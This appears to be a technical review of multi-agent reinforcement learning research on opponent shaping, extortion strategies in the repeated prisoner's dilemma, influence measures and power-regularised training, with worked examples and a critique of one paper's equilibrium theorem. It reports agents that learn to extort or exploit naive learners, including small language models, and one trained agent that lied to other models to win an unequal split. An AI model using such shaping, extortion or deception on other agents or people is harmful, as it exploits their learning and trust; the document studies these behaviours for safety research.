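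Vⱼ(θᵢ′, θⱼ) ≈ Vⱼ(θᵢ, θⱼ) + α∇ᵢVᵢ · ∇ᵢVⱼ

The added product is positive if the change that helps i also helps j. To find out how j should change its own policy, we differentiate with respect to θⱼ. Foerster and colleagues treat ∇ᵢVⱼ as fixed at this point. With one parameter per agent, j's usual gradient then gains an extra term:

α × ∂Vⱼ/∂θᵢ × ∂²Vᵢ/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ

The middle factor is how much j gains or loses when i's policy changes. The last is how much j's policy alters the direction of i's learning. If either is zero, j has no reason to shape i's next step, at least in this approximation.

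In matching pennies with α = 0.1, the extra term is −0.8(2q − 1). If j favours heads, the term pushes it back towards an even mix, because i would otherwise learn to match it. Foerster and colleagues found the same effect in a repeated version of the game. With exact gradients, pairs of LOLA agents ended at the even mix with probability 98.8%, compared with 0% for pairs of naive learners, which treat each other as a fixed part of the environment. LOLA could not have learned to teach i to show heads and then switch to tails itself, because its calculation assumes that j will keep the same policy after i's update.

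Their other main test was the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player cooperates or defects in every round. Defecting always gives a higher score in that round, but each player scores −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. Two naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, while two LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and mostly learned tit-for-tat, in which a player copies the other's last move. In a separate comparison, a LOLA agent averaged −1.28 while shaping a naive learner, which averaged −1.54. That was still better than the −1.99 the naive learner averaged against another naive learner, so power over an agent's learning can benefit that agent as well as harm it.

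LOLA depends on knowing the other agent's parameters and how it learns. In a game where two agents collect coloured coins, they cooperate by leaving each other's colour alone. LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters collected their own colour about 80% of the time. This fell to about 60% when they had to estimate the parameters from behaviour. LOLA also assumes a learning rate for the co-player, which may differ from the real one, as *COLA* (2022) notes. *COLA* adds that the calculation is inconsistent if the co-player is not a naive learner.

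### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Shaping can work without any calculation of gradients. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, describe fixed strategies that make a co-player's own learning work against it. One of them looks only at the previous round:

| Previous round | Extortioner's payoff | Co-player's payoff | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next |
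|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 0 | 5 | 1/2 |
| Only the co-player cooperated | 5 | 0 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Press and Dyson prove that it works by using determinants, but there is a shorter route. Compare each chance in the last column with what the extortioner has just done, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. The changes are −4/26, −13/26, 7/26 and 0. If x is the extortioner's payoff in the previous round and y the co-player's, every one of these changes equals

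(1/26) × [(x − 1) − 3(y − 1)]

The extortioner's rate of cooperation can't rise or fall forever, so over a long game the changes must average out to zero. The average of x − 1 must therefore be three times the average of y − 1. Whatever the co-player does, the extortioner's gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is three times the co-player's, which is an extortion factor of 3.

The co-player can raise its own average payoff only by raising the extortioner's three times as much, and it does best by always cooperating. The extortioner then cooperates in 7/11 of rounds and defects in 4/11. The co-player earns 3 × 7/11 = 21/11, or about 1.91, per round. The extortioner earns 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73, which is more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation.

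A learner that starts by always defecting has a reason to begin moving in this direction. If it cooperates once after a round of mutual defection, it gives up 1 point. The extortioner then cooperates in the next round with probability 7/26. If the learner has gone back to defecting, the extortioner cooperates again with probability 1/2 after each round in which it cooperated. On average, the learner gets 5 points instead of 1 in 7/13 of a round, a gain of 28/13, or about 2.15 points, which is more than the 1 point it gave up.

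Measures that hold policies fixed miss all of this. While both players always defect, the would-be extortioner's POWER is 1, the most it can earn against constant defection. Its adversarial power over the co-player is zero, since it is already giving the co-player the least it can. Yet it has a strategy that would earn 3.73 once the co-player had adapted.

Press and Dyson also show that a player can set its co-player's average payoff at any value between 1 and 3, regardless of how the co-player plays. The player could then slowly adjust that value according to an arbitrary feature of the co-player's last 1,000 moves. This would train the co-player to show that feature, giving the player almost complete control over what the co-player learns to do.

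These results assume a long game in which only average payoffs matter, an extortioner that keeps to its strategy, and a co-player that adjusts its behaviour to raise its own payoff without considering that the extortioner might change. In Press and Dyson's simulations with an extortion factor of 5, the co-player ended up cooperating fully in all ten cases they show and in many more that they tried, but they did not prove that every such learner does.

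If the co-player refuses to adapt and keeps defecting, both players earn 1 per round, so the co-player gets 0.91 less than if it had adapted and the extortioner gets 2.73 less. Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum game, where one person proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Refusing makes sense only if the extortioner might notice and offer better terms.

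People often refuse to give in to extortion. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) matched participants with either an extortioner or a generous co-player. The extortioners did better than each person they played, but they earned less than the generous co-players because people would not cooperate fully with them. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* found that extortion earned more than generosity when the game was long enough and participants knew they were playing a computer. An extortioner's power thus depends on whether the other player treats it as open to persuasion.

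*Outlearning extortioners* (Chen and Fu, 2023) describes "unbending" strategies against which an extortioner does best by offering a fair split. If the extortioner adapts to maximise its own payoff, a player that keeps to an unbending strategy shapes the extortioner's behaviour, rather than the reverse.

### Influence on actions and influence on welfare

In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques and colleagues (2019) reward an agent for its causal effect on what other agents do. The agent estimates this effect by considering what else it could have done and how the others would then have acted. On average, its influence on another agent equals the mutual information between its action and the other agent's response.

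Transfer empowerment replaces actual influence with potential influence. van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, define agent j's transfer empowerment over agent i in state s as

E(j → i | s) = max I(Aⱼ,ₜ; Aᵢ,ₜ₊₁ | s)

This is ordinary empowerment with i's next action in place of the later state.

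Suppose j operates a traffic signal and i is a driver who always obeys it. If j shows red and green equally often, social influence and transfer empowerment are both 1 bit. If j shows red a tenth of the time, social influence falls to 0.47 bits, and if j always shows green, it is zero. Transfer empowerment is 1 bit in every case because the driver would obey either color, so it is the better measure of what j could do.

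The difference also matters in training. Social influence can't exceed the entropy of the agent's own actions, so rewarding it may encourage an agent to keep varying its behaviour after it has found a good policy. Transfer empowerment does not have this problem. Van der Heiden and colleagues use it to train the agent that responds, so that team members react to one another instead of relying on fixed expectations. In three cooperative tasks, this reward, or a related one based on the team's joint influence, produced higher returns and more frequent success. Jaques and colleagues also report higher collective returns in all three of their experiments.

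These results show that influence can help agents coordinate, but neither measure depends on whether the influence benefits anyone. Suppose the signal tells the driver which of two equally fast lanes to take. The operator has 1 bit of influence over the driver's action but none over the driver's welfare. Now suppose there is only one lane, and the operator sets a toll that the driver pays afterwards. The operator can take everything the driver earns without changing the driver's actions, so its influence over them is zero bits.

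*Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents* (2021) comes closer to measuring welfare. It trains a network to estimate the return each other agent could expect if one agent repeatedly took a particular action in a particular state, and defines influence as the effect on those estimates. Jaques and colleagues had similarly suggested that an agent could simulate how its actions affect another's expected return, as a possible basis for a kind of empathy.

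The information measures could also account for learning by comparing j's behaviour before an update with i's action after it. In matching pennies, i chooses without seeing j's coin, so j's transfer empowerment within a round is zero. Across one update, j can make i's chance of showing heads either 0.7 or 0.3, which gives j 0.12 bits of empowerment. This small amount was enough for j to win 0.2 points per round. Shah and colleagues (2026) leave the use of empowerment to measure influence over other agents for future work.

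### Experiments with learning-aware agents

Unlike LOLA, more recent shaping methods don't need access to the co-player's parameters. Meulemans and colleagues train an agent over a long sequence of games, during which its co-player updates its policy after each batch. The agent remembers the earlier games and is trained to maximize its total return over the whole sequence. It can therefore learn to accept lower returns early on if this changes the co-player's policy in a way that raises the agent's total return.

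Most learners update on a batch of B games at once, so a single action has only about 1/B of the influence on the update. But the updated policy then affects all of the next B games. COALA-PG gives an action credit for its later effects on the whole batch. Agents with the same kind of neural network, trained with methods that handled the batch differently, defected from the beginning and earned less. An auditor who tests for power over learning with a poorly designed shaper could therefore conclude that there is none when there is a good deal.

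In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained with COALA-PG against naive learners first kept the naive learners cooperating, then exploited them towards the end of the sequence. Learning-aware agents came to cooperate with each other when their training group also contained naive learners, but stayed in mutual defection when they trained only with each other. Meulemans and colleagues explain that naive learners give learning-aware agents a reason to move from defection towards extortion, and that extortion turns into cooperation when two extortioners meet.

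They also used this idea to explain LOLA. When each LOLA agent looked only a few of its co-player's updates ahead, the two cooperated. When each looked many updates ahead, they tried to extort each other and both earned little. They then froze the policy of an agent that looked 20 updates ahead and trained a new naive learner against it. The frozen policy extorted the learner into unfair cooperation.

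The second environment was a simplified version of the game CleanUp, in which two agents harvest apples that grow faster when someone cleans a nearby river. Either agent can "zap" the other, which freezes it for a while. Agents trained with COALA-PG shaped naive learners into doing more of the cleaning and less zapping. The naive learners did an unfair share of the work, but their average reward was higher than when the other agent had trained with a competing method.

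Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested shaping with language models in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*. They used two copies of Gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model, each of which chose its move by producing a single token. One copy was a naive learner that updated after each episode of 20 rounds. The other, the shaper, updated only after five episodes, and its prompt included a running count of all the outcomes so far. The copies played several games, including chicken, where both players do worst if neither gives way, and the stag hunt, where both do best by hunting a stag together but a player who tries it alone gets nothing.

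| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Naive co-player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper if both cooperate | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

These are average payoffs per round after training. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector gets 4, and each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. The shaper therefore got almost the highest payoff possible, and far more than Press and Dyson's kind of extortion could enforce.

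The co-player's payoff of 0.10 is odd, because the co-player could have guaranteed itself 1 by always defecting. The same kind of learner did learn to defect against another naive learner, so the shaper must have affected what it learned. But it ended far from a best response, and a learner that explored more or trained differently might have done better. The 0.10 is therefore better evidence about this learner than about how much power a shaper would have over a more capable one.

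To test whether the shaper's extra information was enough to explain its success, Garcia Segura and colleagues also gave one of two naive learners a count of the outcomes so far in the current episode. This made no real difference in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. In chicken, the better-informed player averaged 2.60 and its opponent 1.38. The researchers then changed the labels on the opponent's moves, which also changed its initial tendency to give way. The better-informed player now got 1.00 and its opponent 3.00, so the learners' starting policies had decided the result. A shaper trained against an opponent with the new labels still got close to 3.

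The experiments used one small model, one-token moves and games with two options, so they leave open what larger models could do with ordinary language. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) gives examples in which agents exchange messages. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning lied about which player had the stronger hand, and two other models, GPT-5 nano and GPT OSS 120B, accepted its claim and the unequal split it proposed. Both models were fixed, so the agent had learned to exploit them, but testing its power over their learning would require letting them update.

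### What a measure would have to specify

Meulemans and colleagues note that adding every agent's parameters to the state makes shaping an ordinary single-agent problem, provided that the co-players' learning rules stay the same. By analogy with one-step adversarial power, we could define j's power over i's learning as the most that j can lower i's return after K updates, compared with what that return would be if j followed a reference policy.

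Calculating this requires a full description of how i learns, including the learning rate, the batch size, the starting policy and the share of i's experience that comes from j. If i learns from games with 100 different partners, j usually has much less influence than if j is i's only partner. Measuring power over a gradient learner also gives little information about power over a person who resents unfair treatment.

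The number of updates matters as much. In the matching pennies example, suppose the reference policy is an even mix, which leaves i at p = 0.5. Agent j instead shows heads for K updates and then switches to tails. The loss to i in the first round after the switch is 4αK, up to a maximum of 1:

| Learning rate | 1 update | 2 updates | 3 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |
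| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These figures leave out what i earns while it is learning. With a learning rate of 0.1 and three updates, i earns 0, 0.4 and 0.8 before losing 1. A measure based only on the final round would give the maximum possible power, even though i gained 0.2 overall. The analyst therefore has to decide whether to count the returns during learning, as Meulemans and colleagues do in their training objective.

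The choice of reference policy can change the measured reduction just as much. In Garcia Segura and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, the co-player earned 0.90 less against the shaper than against another naive learner. If the reference were a player that always cooperated, a good learner would earn 4 by defecting, and the reduction would be 3.90. If the reference were the shaper's own usual behaviour, the reduction would be zero.

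Even with all three choices fixed, an experiment like this one gives only a lower bound on the harm the shaper could do to its co-player. The shaper was trying to maximise its own payoff, so it hurt the co-player only where doing so raised that payoff. In chicken it left the co-player with 1.01, although each would have lost 5 in a crash. Measuring the most harm it could do would require training another shaper to minimise the co-player's return, and restarting the co-player's learning for each attempt.

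## Penalising power during training

Measuring how far one agent can steer another's learning requires restarting the learner for every attempt. This takes too long to repeat at each step of training, so a training penalty needs a measure that is faster to compute. Li and Dennis (AAMAS 2023) use one-step adversarial power, the largest loss a co-player could inflict with a single action, and subtract it from each agent's objective.

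### The penalised objective

Starting from state s, agent i tries to maximise

Uᵢ(π | s) = task return from s − λ × Σ power(i, j | sₜ, π)

The sum runs over the states sₜ that the agents pass through when they all follow the policies π. λ sets the weight of the power penalty. At λ = 0, the agent optimises only its task return, and as λ rises, it gives up more of that return to reduce its exposure to its co-player. With more than two agents, Li and Dennis average the power of all the co-players.

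They illustrate the trade-off with the game described earlier, which they call the Attack-Defense game. X earns 3 unless the other player picks Z, and Y always earns 2. An agent that plays X could lose all 3 points if the other player switched to Z, so its penalised value is 3 − 3λ. An agent that plays Y can't lose any points, so its value stays at 2. The safe action, Y, therefore has the higher penalised value when λ is above 1/3.

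The risky value can also be written as 3(1 − λ), which is what X would earn on average if the co-player turned hostile with probability λ. In a one-step game, an agent with λ = 1/3 therefore treats its co-player as if it had a one in three chance of attacking.

A larger version of the game offers several degrees of caution. The last two columns below follow from the payoffs:

| Action | Usual reward | Reward under attack | Penalised value | Best when λ is |
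|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −2 | 3 − 5λ | below 0.2 |
| B | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 − 2.5λ | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| C | 2 | 0.75 | 2 − 1.25λ | 0.4 to 0.67 |
| D | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 − 0.5λ | 0.67 to 1 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 1 | above 1 |

The last row shows that a penalty with λ above 1 makes the agent give up reward just so that it can't lose it. The agent chooses E, even though D usually earns more and never earns less, because under E it has no extra half point for anyone to take away.

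Over several steps, the same thing can happen at a much lower λ, because the sum includes a possible loss again at every step where it could occur. Suppose an agent is making a soup worth 20, a co-player could ruin it at any of five steps, and there is no time to make another. The co-player's power is 20 at each of those steps, or 100 in total. At λ = 0.25 the penalty is 25, so making the soup brings a net return of −5 and the agent would do better not to cook. Whoever sets λ therefore has to consider how long rewards are exposed to attack as well as how likely an attack is.

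### Why the penalty applies in every state

Li and Dennis explain why it is not enough to maximise the penalised objective from the start of the game. Suppose the best policy from the start is for agents to work independently, because an assembly line would make each of them a single point of failure. Then one agent does something unexpected, and the team ends up in a state it would never have reached otherwise.

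The agents' behaviour in that state affects the objective at the start only through the power term, which compares the usual return with the return after a deviation. The more reward the agents would collect after the deviation, the smaller the measured power. Judged from the start, the best plan for that state is therefore to maximise reward and ignore power. The agents would respond to a colleague's failure by forming an assembly line with that colleague, trusting it more when they ought to be more cautious.

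Li and Dennis therefore require each agent to maximise the penalised objective from every state, including states that arise only if an agent deviates. They call a policy that does this a power-regularised best response. If every agent's policy is such a response to the others' policies, the agents are in a power-regularising equilibrium.

### The equilibrium theorem

Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if the players can randomise. His theorem assumes that each combination of actions has a fixed payoff. The penalty violates this assumption because an agent's exposure depends on the policies as a whole. Li and Dennis avoid the problem by turning power into an ordinary risk inside another game.

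Li and Dennis define a p-adversarial game, which begins at some state s and lasts T steps. With probability p, an adversary intervenes once, at a random step, and chooses the action of a randomly chosen co-player to hurt the agent as much as possible. Otherwise, everyone follows their own policy. Li and Dennis claim that when p = λ, an agent's expected return in this game equals its penalised objective in the original game. An equilibrium of the adversarial game would then also be an equilibrium of the original game with the penalty.

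The two quantities are not equal, however, unless the game has only one step. The adversary intervenes with probability p and is equally likely to choose any of the T steps, so the chance that it acts at a particular step is p/T. Without discounting, the agent's expected return is

task return − (p/T) × Σ power

With p = λ, this weights each step's power by λ/T instead of λ. For example, in a game of ten steps with a task return of 10, a power of 2 at every step, and λ = 0.5, the penalised objective is 10 − 0.5 × 20 = 0. In the adversarial game, half the episodes contain one deviation that lowers the return by 2, so the expected return is 9. In their proof, Li and Dennis give the adversary a chance of λ/T at each step, but in the last line they multiply the total power by λ instead of λ/T.

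Setting p = λT corrects the weights, but p is a probability and can't exceed 1, so the construction works only for λ up to 1/T. Li and Dennis's cooking experiments last 105 steps, which puts the limit at about 0.0095. One experiment used λ = 0.0001, which is within the limit, but the other used λ = 0.25, which would require p = 26.25.

The definition itself has a more serious problem. Suppose A and B share all rewards, λ = 0.5, and B acts first. If B does its usual job, the game ends and they get 10. If B does anything else, A must choose between finishing alone, for a reward of 6, and a joint plan that relies on B again. The joint plan earns 8 if B then does its part and nothing if it doesn't. Which option should A plan to take if B doesn't do its usual job at the start?

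| A's plan if B slips | Penalised value after the slip | Penalised value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Joint plan | 8 − 0.5 × 8 = 4 | 10 − 0.5 × (10 − 8) = 9 |
| Finish alone | 6 | 10 − 0.5 × (10 − 6) = 8 |

After the slip, A should finish alone, but at the start A should intend to use the joint plan, because that reduces the loss B's slip would cause. Randomising between the plans doesn't help, since any chance of the joint plan lowers the value after the slip and any chance of finishing alone lowers the value at the start. So A has no policy that is best from both states. B's policy can't resolve the conflict either, because B shares the rewards and always gains by doing its job. This game therefore has no power-regularising equilibrium, so the theorem is false as stated.

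Correcting the weights does not fix it. The game has three steps, so λ = 0.3 is below 1/T = 1/3. At that value, finishing alone still scores higher after the slip (6 against 5.6), and the joint plan still scores higher at the start (9.4 against 8.8).

The conflict has the same cause as the misplaced trust that Li and Dennis wanted to avoid. Applied from the start, the objective allows for one deviation, which B's slip uses up, but applied from the state after the slip, it restarts the count, so B might deviate again. Economists and control theorists call such problems time-inconsistent. *Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes the general case, in which the problems an agent faces at two states may have different best policies. The usual response is to treat the agent's later selves as separate players and look for a policy that none of them wants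 to depart from.

Backward induction finds a policy of this kind by settling the last decision first, then each earlier one given the decisions that will follow. In the example, B would do its part in the joint plan if asked, but A chooses to finish alone after a slip, and B does its job at the start. This gives A a penalised value of 8 at the start, although another policy would give it 9. This kind of equilibrium is weaker than the one Li and Dennis define, because each choice is best given the agent's own later choices, but the policy as a whole may not be best from every state.

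This weaker equilibrium always exists in a finite game with a fixed number of steps, for any λ of zero or more. At a single state, with later behaviour fixed, an agent's penalised value is a linear function of its own action probabilities plus λ times the lowest of several linear functions, one for each hostile action. The value is therefore continuous and concave, and a standard extension of Nash's theorem covers such payoffs. Applying the extension at each state, from the last step backwards, produces the full set of policies. Li and Dennis build their policies in the same way, but then treat a best choice at each state as if it were a best policy from that state.

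For a single agent whose discounting changes over time, *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) proves a similar existence result by backward induction, but notes that it isn't always philosophically clear that the agent should play the resulting policy. Here it seems clear enough that A should, because the weaker equilibrium makes A rely less on a partner that has just failed, which is why Li and Dennis wanted the penalty to apply in every state. *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems* (2021) develops learning methods that aim directly for such policies. Stronger versions of the equilibrium are harder to guarantee. *Variance strikes back* (2025), which studies games where players care about variance as well as average reward, cites a problem in which one stronger version does not exist.

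### Injecting hostile actions

Li and Dennis based the simpler of their two training algorithms, Sample Based Power Regularization (SBPR), on the adversarial game. Before each practice run, the program chooses one agent to train and one co-player to disrupt. At every step, with probability p = λ, it replaces the co-player's action with one chosen to hurt the agent being trained. Only that agent learns from the run. It receives ordinary task rewards, with no explicit penalty, and becomes cautious because its co-player sometimes acts against it.

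A separate policy, which learns alongside the agents, chooses the hostile actions. This adversary acts for one step, and its reward rises as the agent's immediate reward and estimated future return fall. The program alternates between training each agent and training the adversary it faces.

In the adversarial game used for the proof, the adversary acts at most once, whereas in SBPR it can act at any step, however often it has acted before. With p = 0.25 and 105 steps, the adversary in SBPR takes over about 26 times per run, while three out of four runs of the adversarial game would contain no hostile action.

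For the stated objective, the change is an improvement when λ is small. If hostile actions are rare, the expected loss from them is roughly p times the summed power, so each step's power gets the full weight λ. When λ is large, the hostile actions interact and the approximation becomes inaccurate. The soup that a co-player could ruin at any of five steps survives with probability 0.75⁵. Its value under SBPR is therefore 4.75, so it is still worth making, but the formula gives −5.

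Independent disruptions also remove the conflict between A's plans. If B turns hostile half the time at every step, the joint plan is worth 4 after a slip and finishing alone is worth 6, as before. At the start, planning to finish alone is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 6 = 8, and the joint plan is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = 7. Finishing alone is now best from both states, because a slip no longer gives B a clean record.

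Researchers had already studied this kind of disruption for single agents. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (2019), an adversary takes over an agent's action with a fixed probability at each step, and the agent learns the policy that does best under those conditions. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) gives a Bellman equation for this problem, which calculates the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. Where such an equation holds, the best policy from one state remains the best from later ones.

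SBPR's main weakness appears when λ is very small. At p = 0.0001, only about one run in 96 contains a hostile action, so most batches of experience give the agent no reason to be careful, while an occasional batch gives it an overwhelming reason.

### A penalty at every step

The second algorithm, Power Regularization via Intrinsic Motivation (PRIM), calculates the penalty explicitly. At each step of a practice run, the program does the following:

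1. It records the agent's reward r and the next state s′ when both agents act as usual.
2. It returns the simulator to the previous state and repeats the step with the co-player's action replaced by the adversary's, recording the reward r* and next state s*.
3. It estimates the co-player's power as [r + γV(s′)] − [r* + γV(s*)], where V is a network that predicts the agent's future return.
4. It gives the agent the task reward minus λ times this power.

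The run then continues from s′, so the hostile action never happens in the run itself. Disruptions are rare under SBPR, but PRIM simulates one at every step and gives it a weight of λ, which produces much steadier training data. However, PRIM needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state. A robot in a real kitchen can't undo its last move and repeat it with a hostile colleague. Li and Dennis suggest that a learned model of the environment might eventually replace the simulator.

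Their pseudocode departs from the formula they set out to optimise. The formula measures power as a loss of task return. In the pseudocode, however, V learns from rewards that already include the penalty, and no second network predicts task return alone. Substituting the estimated power into the agent's reward then gives

V(s) = (1 − λ)[r + γV(s′)] + λ[r* + γV(s*)]

This is the value the state would have if the co-player turned hostile with probability λ at every step. A program that follows the pseudocode therefore has the same target as SBPR, but calculates it instead of sampling. It also avoids the negative value for the soup and the conflict between A's plans. The algorithm may behave better than the objective it was meant to implement.

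Both algorithms need several further measures to work at a reasonable speed. The agents learn with proximal policy optimization, a widely used method that compares the results of different actions within a batch. PRIM therefore calculates power for the actions the agents took, since an average over their policies would not show which action had raised it. Training also begins from random states, which helps the agents learn tasks that require long sequences of actions. It also trains V on states that normally arise only after sabotage; otherwise, V's estimate of the harm from a hostile action could be badly wrong.

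### The shared pot

Li and Dennis tested both algorithms in a version of Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook and deliver soup on a grid. One agent can reach only onions and the other only tomatoes. A soup needs three of the same ingredient and earns a shared reward of 20. Each agent has a private pot some distance away, and both can reach a closer pot in the middle. Neither agent can take an ingredient back out of a pot.

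In 105 steps, the agents can make nine soups if one uses the middle pot and the other uses its private pot. If both use their private pots they make eight, and if they form an assembly line at the middle pot they make seven. The nine-soup plan leaves the agent at the middle pot vulnerable, because the tomato agent passes that pot on the way to its private one and could drop a tomato in among the onions.

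Li and Dennis ran each method five times with λ = 0.25. The table gives averages and standard deviations, with power summed over each episode. They measured power by trying every possible hostile action and playing out the rest of the episode, so errors in the learned adversary or in V did not affect the measurement.

| Method | Task reward | Power over agent 0 | Power over agent 1 | Penalised objective, agents 0 and 1 |
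|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 104.9 ± 0.2 | 217 ± 48 | 204 ± 26 | 50.6, 53.9 |
| SBPR | 94.2 ± 0.0 | 118 ± 40 | 71 ± 14 | 64.6, 76.4 |
| PRIM | 94.4 ± 0.1 | 86 ± 9 | 77 ± 19 | 72.9, 75.2 |

The rewards are lower than 20 per soup, presumably because of discounting. Both algorithms earned about a tenth less reward than ordinary training, roughly the difference between nine soups and eight. Total power over the two agents fell by 55% with SBPR and 61% with PRIM. PRIM's advantage over SBPR appears only for agent 0, and it is suggestive at best, given five runs and a spread of 40 in SBPR's figure. The advantage of both over ordinary training is much clearer.

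Some power remained even when the agents probably cooked separately, because they share the reward and either can lower the other's return by wasting a step on its own soup. The power figures for ordinary training are about twice the total task reward. They are this high because they are summed over steps and count the same soup at every step where the co-player could spoil it, even though an agent can't lose more reward than it has in this game.

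Li and Dennis then removed parts of PRIM to see which ones mattered. When they replaced the learned adversary with a search over all six actions, the penalised objectives were 71.1 and 70.1, close to the original. This is reassuring about the learned adversary, which is needed only when there are too many actions to search. The adversary normally learns from how much worse its action makes things than V predicted. Without that comparison, it often failed to settle on the harmful action, but the agents' objectives were 74.0 and 79.5, slightly higher than before and within the spread of the runs.

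Replacing V with full simulations of what would happen next slowed training so much that the agents completed only two million steps in the time allowed and never delivered a soup. Their measured power was also zero, because an agent that earns no reward has none to lose. Li and Dennis ran this variant three times.

### The explosion

In a second experiment, Li and Dennis tested a much larger loss than a spoiled soup. They kept the kitchen's layout but treated the ingredients as chemicals and the pots as test tubes. Mixing the two chemicals causes an explosion and a penalty of 100,000. They set λ to 0.0001, so a potential explosion adds about 10 to the power penalty at each step where the co-player could cause it.

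| Method | Task reward | Power over agent 0 | Power over agent 1 | Penalised objective, agents 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 104.7 ± 0.4 | 139,950 ± 171,647 | 242,364 ± 182,484 | 90.7, 80.5 |
| SBPR | 105.0 ± 0.0 | 297,351 ± 148,585 | 78,370 ± 156,414 | 75.2, 97.1 |
| SBPR, adversary that always interacts | 65.5 ± 16.2 | 174 ± 176 | 218 ± 213 | 65.5, 65.5 |
| PRIM | 94.2 ± 0.0 | 138 ± 3 | 132 ± 41 | 94.2, 94.2 |

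PRIM reduced power by a factor of more than a thousand and again lowered the task reward by about a tenth. This is the paper's strongest result, and it varied little between runs. An agent trained only for the task cannot tell a shared test tube that might explode from a shared pot of soup, because it earns the same reward from both as long as its co-player behaves.

SBPR did not reduce power in these runs. The total over both agents was about 376,000, compared with 382,000 for ordinary training, and the task reward of 105.0 means the agents were still using the nine-soup plan. The averages and spreads are consistent with agent 0 being exposed in four runs and agent 1 in the fifth, by somewhat under 400,000 each time. Li and Dennis had expected SBPR to fail at such a small λ and report that it did better than that, but only after a good deal of tuning. Depending on the settings, the agents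 either ignored power or formed an assembly line, which avoided the explosion but produced less than PRIM's solution.

The row with an adversary that always interacts comes from three runs of a further test. "Interact" is the action that drops an ingredient into the pot, so this adversary is dangerous from the start of training. SBPR's usual adversary starts out harmless, which gives the agents time to learn to cook. Agents trained with the dangerous one learned to avoid exposure but earned far less reward. Adversarial training in cooperative tasks often has this problem, because an agent rewarded for a teammate's losses can wreck the task before anyone learns it. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) calls a related problem self-sabotage and proposes a general way to prevent it.

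The experiment also shows that the exposed agent has to act on the penalty, because the objective penalises an agent for power that others have over it but not for power that it has over others. When agent 0 is exposed, agent 1 scores higher under the nine-soup plan, where its penalised objective is about 105, than if both agents use their private pots, where it is 94.2. Agent 0 can protect itself by moving to its private pot, but if the only remedy were for agent 1 to give something up, agent 1 would have no reason to do so.

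### Penalising power over messages

Piazza, Karimi and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Coordination under Misaligned Communication via Power Regularization*, extend the penalty to agents that send each other messages. A co-player can do harm by acting badly or by lying, so they account for adversarial messages as well as adversarial actions. With several co-players, they use the largest power any one of them holds instead of the average.

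In one test, a blue agent must time its door's opening to match a red agent's, and earns more the sooner it succeeds. It receives a message about whether the red agent is cooperating, and uses this to decide whether to open the door at once or wait. After ordinary training, the blue agent earned 1.000 when everyone cooperated but 0.368 when the red side was hostile and sent false messages. After training with λ = 0.75, it earned 0.497 against the hostile side, almost the same as an agent trained with false messages from the beginning.

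The penalised agent learned to wait a step whatever the message said. This protection gained it 0.13 against adversaries, but in the cooperative setting where it trained, it lost more than half its reward and earned only 0.464. That trade would be worthwhile only if adversaries were very common. Piazza and colleagues describe the strategy as "slightly more cautious".

The results were better in a game where three predators search for prey. Predators trained in the ordinary way always succeeded when they cooperated, but succeeded 84% of the time without messages and never in a competitive setting with messages. Predators trained with λ = 0.25 succeeded every time in all three conditions, so the penalty did not visibly reduce their success in this game.

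In the door game, Piazza and colleagues used a shortcut that changes what they penalise. They add λ times the immediate reward the agent would have received under the hostile action and message, and leave out all later rewards. The same shortcut would fail in Li and Dennis's kitchen, where dropping a tomato in the onion soup doesn't reduce the reward until the soup is due for delivery.

### Untested cases

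Li and Dennis developed their theory for agents with different rewards, but the agents in both kitchens shared the same reward. Of their experiments, only the small Attack-Defense game had payoffs that could differ, and there each player could protect itself alone. When rewards are shared, an agent that harms its co-player also harms itself, so no agent gains by holding on to power. Agents with competing goals might well gain by it, and the penalty would not stop them from acquiring more power.

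Li and Dennis also did not measure what a co-player could do by deviating for more than one step. Under the stated objective, a co-player that needs two wrong moves in a row to do any damage has no power during normal operation, as in the pump example. Both algorithms, as described in the pseudocode, do slightly better, because their estimates of the agent's future return allow for further hostile actions. A first wrong move lowers that estimate, so PRIM penalises it slightly and SBPR's adversary has some incentive to make it. But both algorithms give the second wrong move a probability of only λ, whereas an attacker who controls the co-player would be certain to make it. Both kitchens had only two agents, so Li and Dennis could not test joint deviations by several co-players either.

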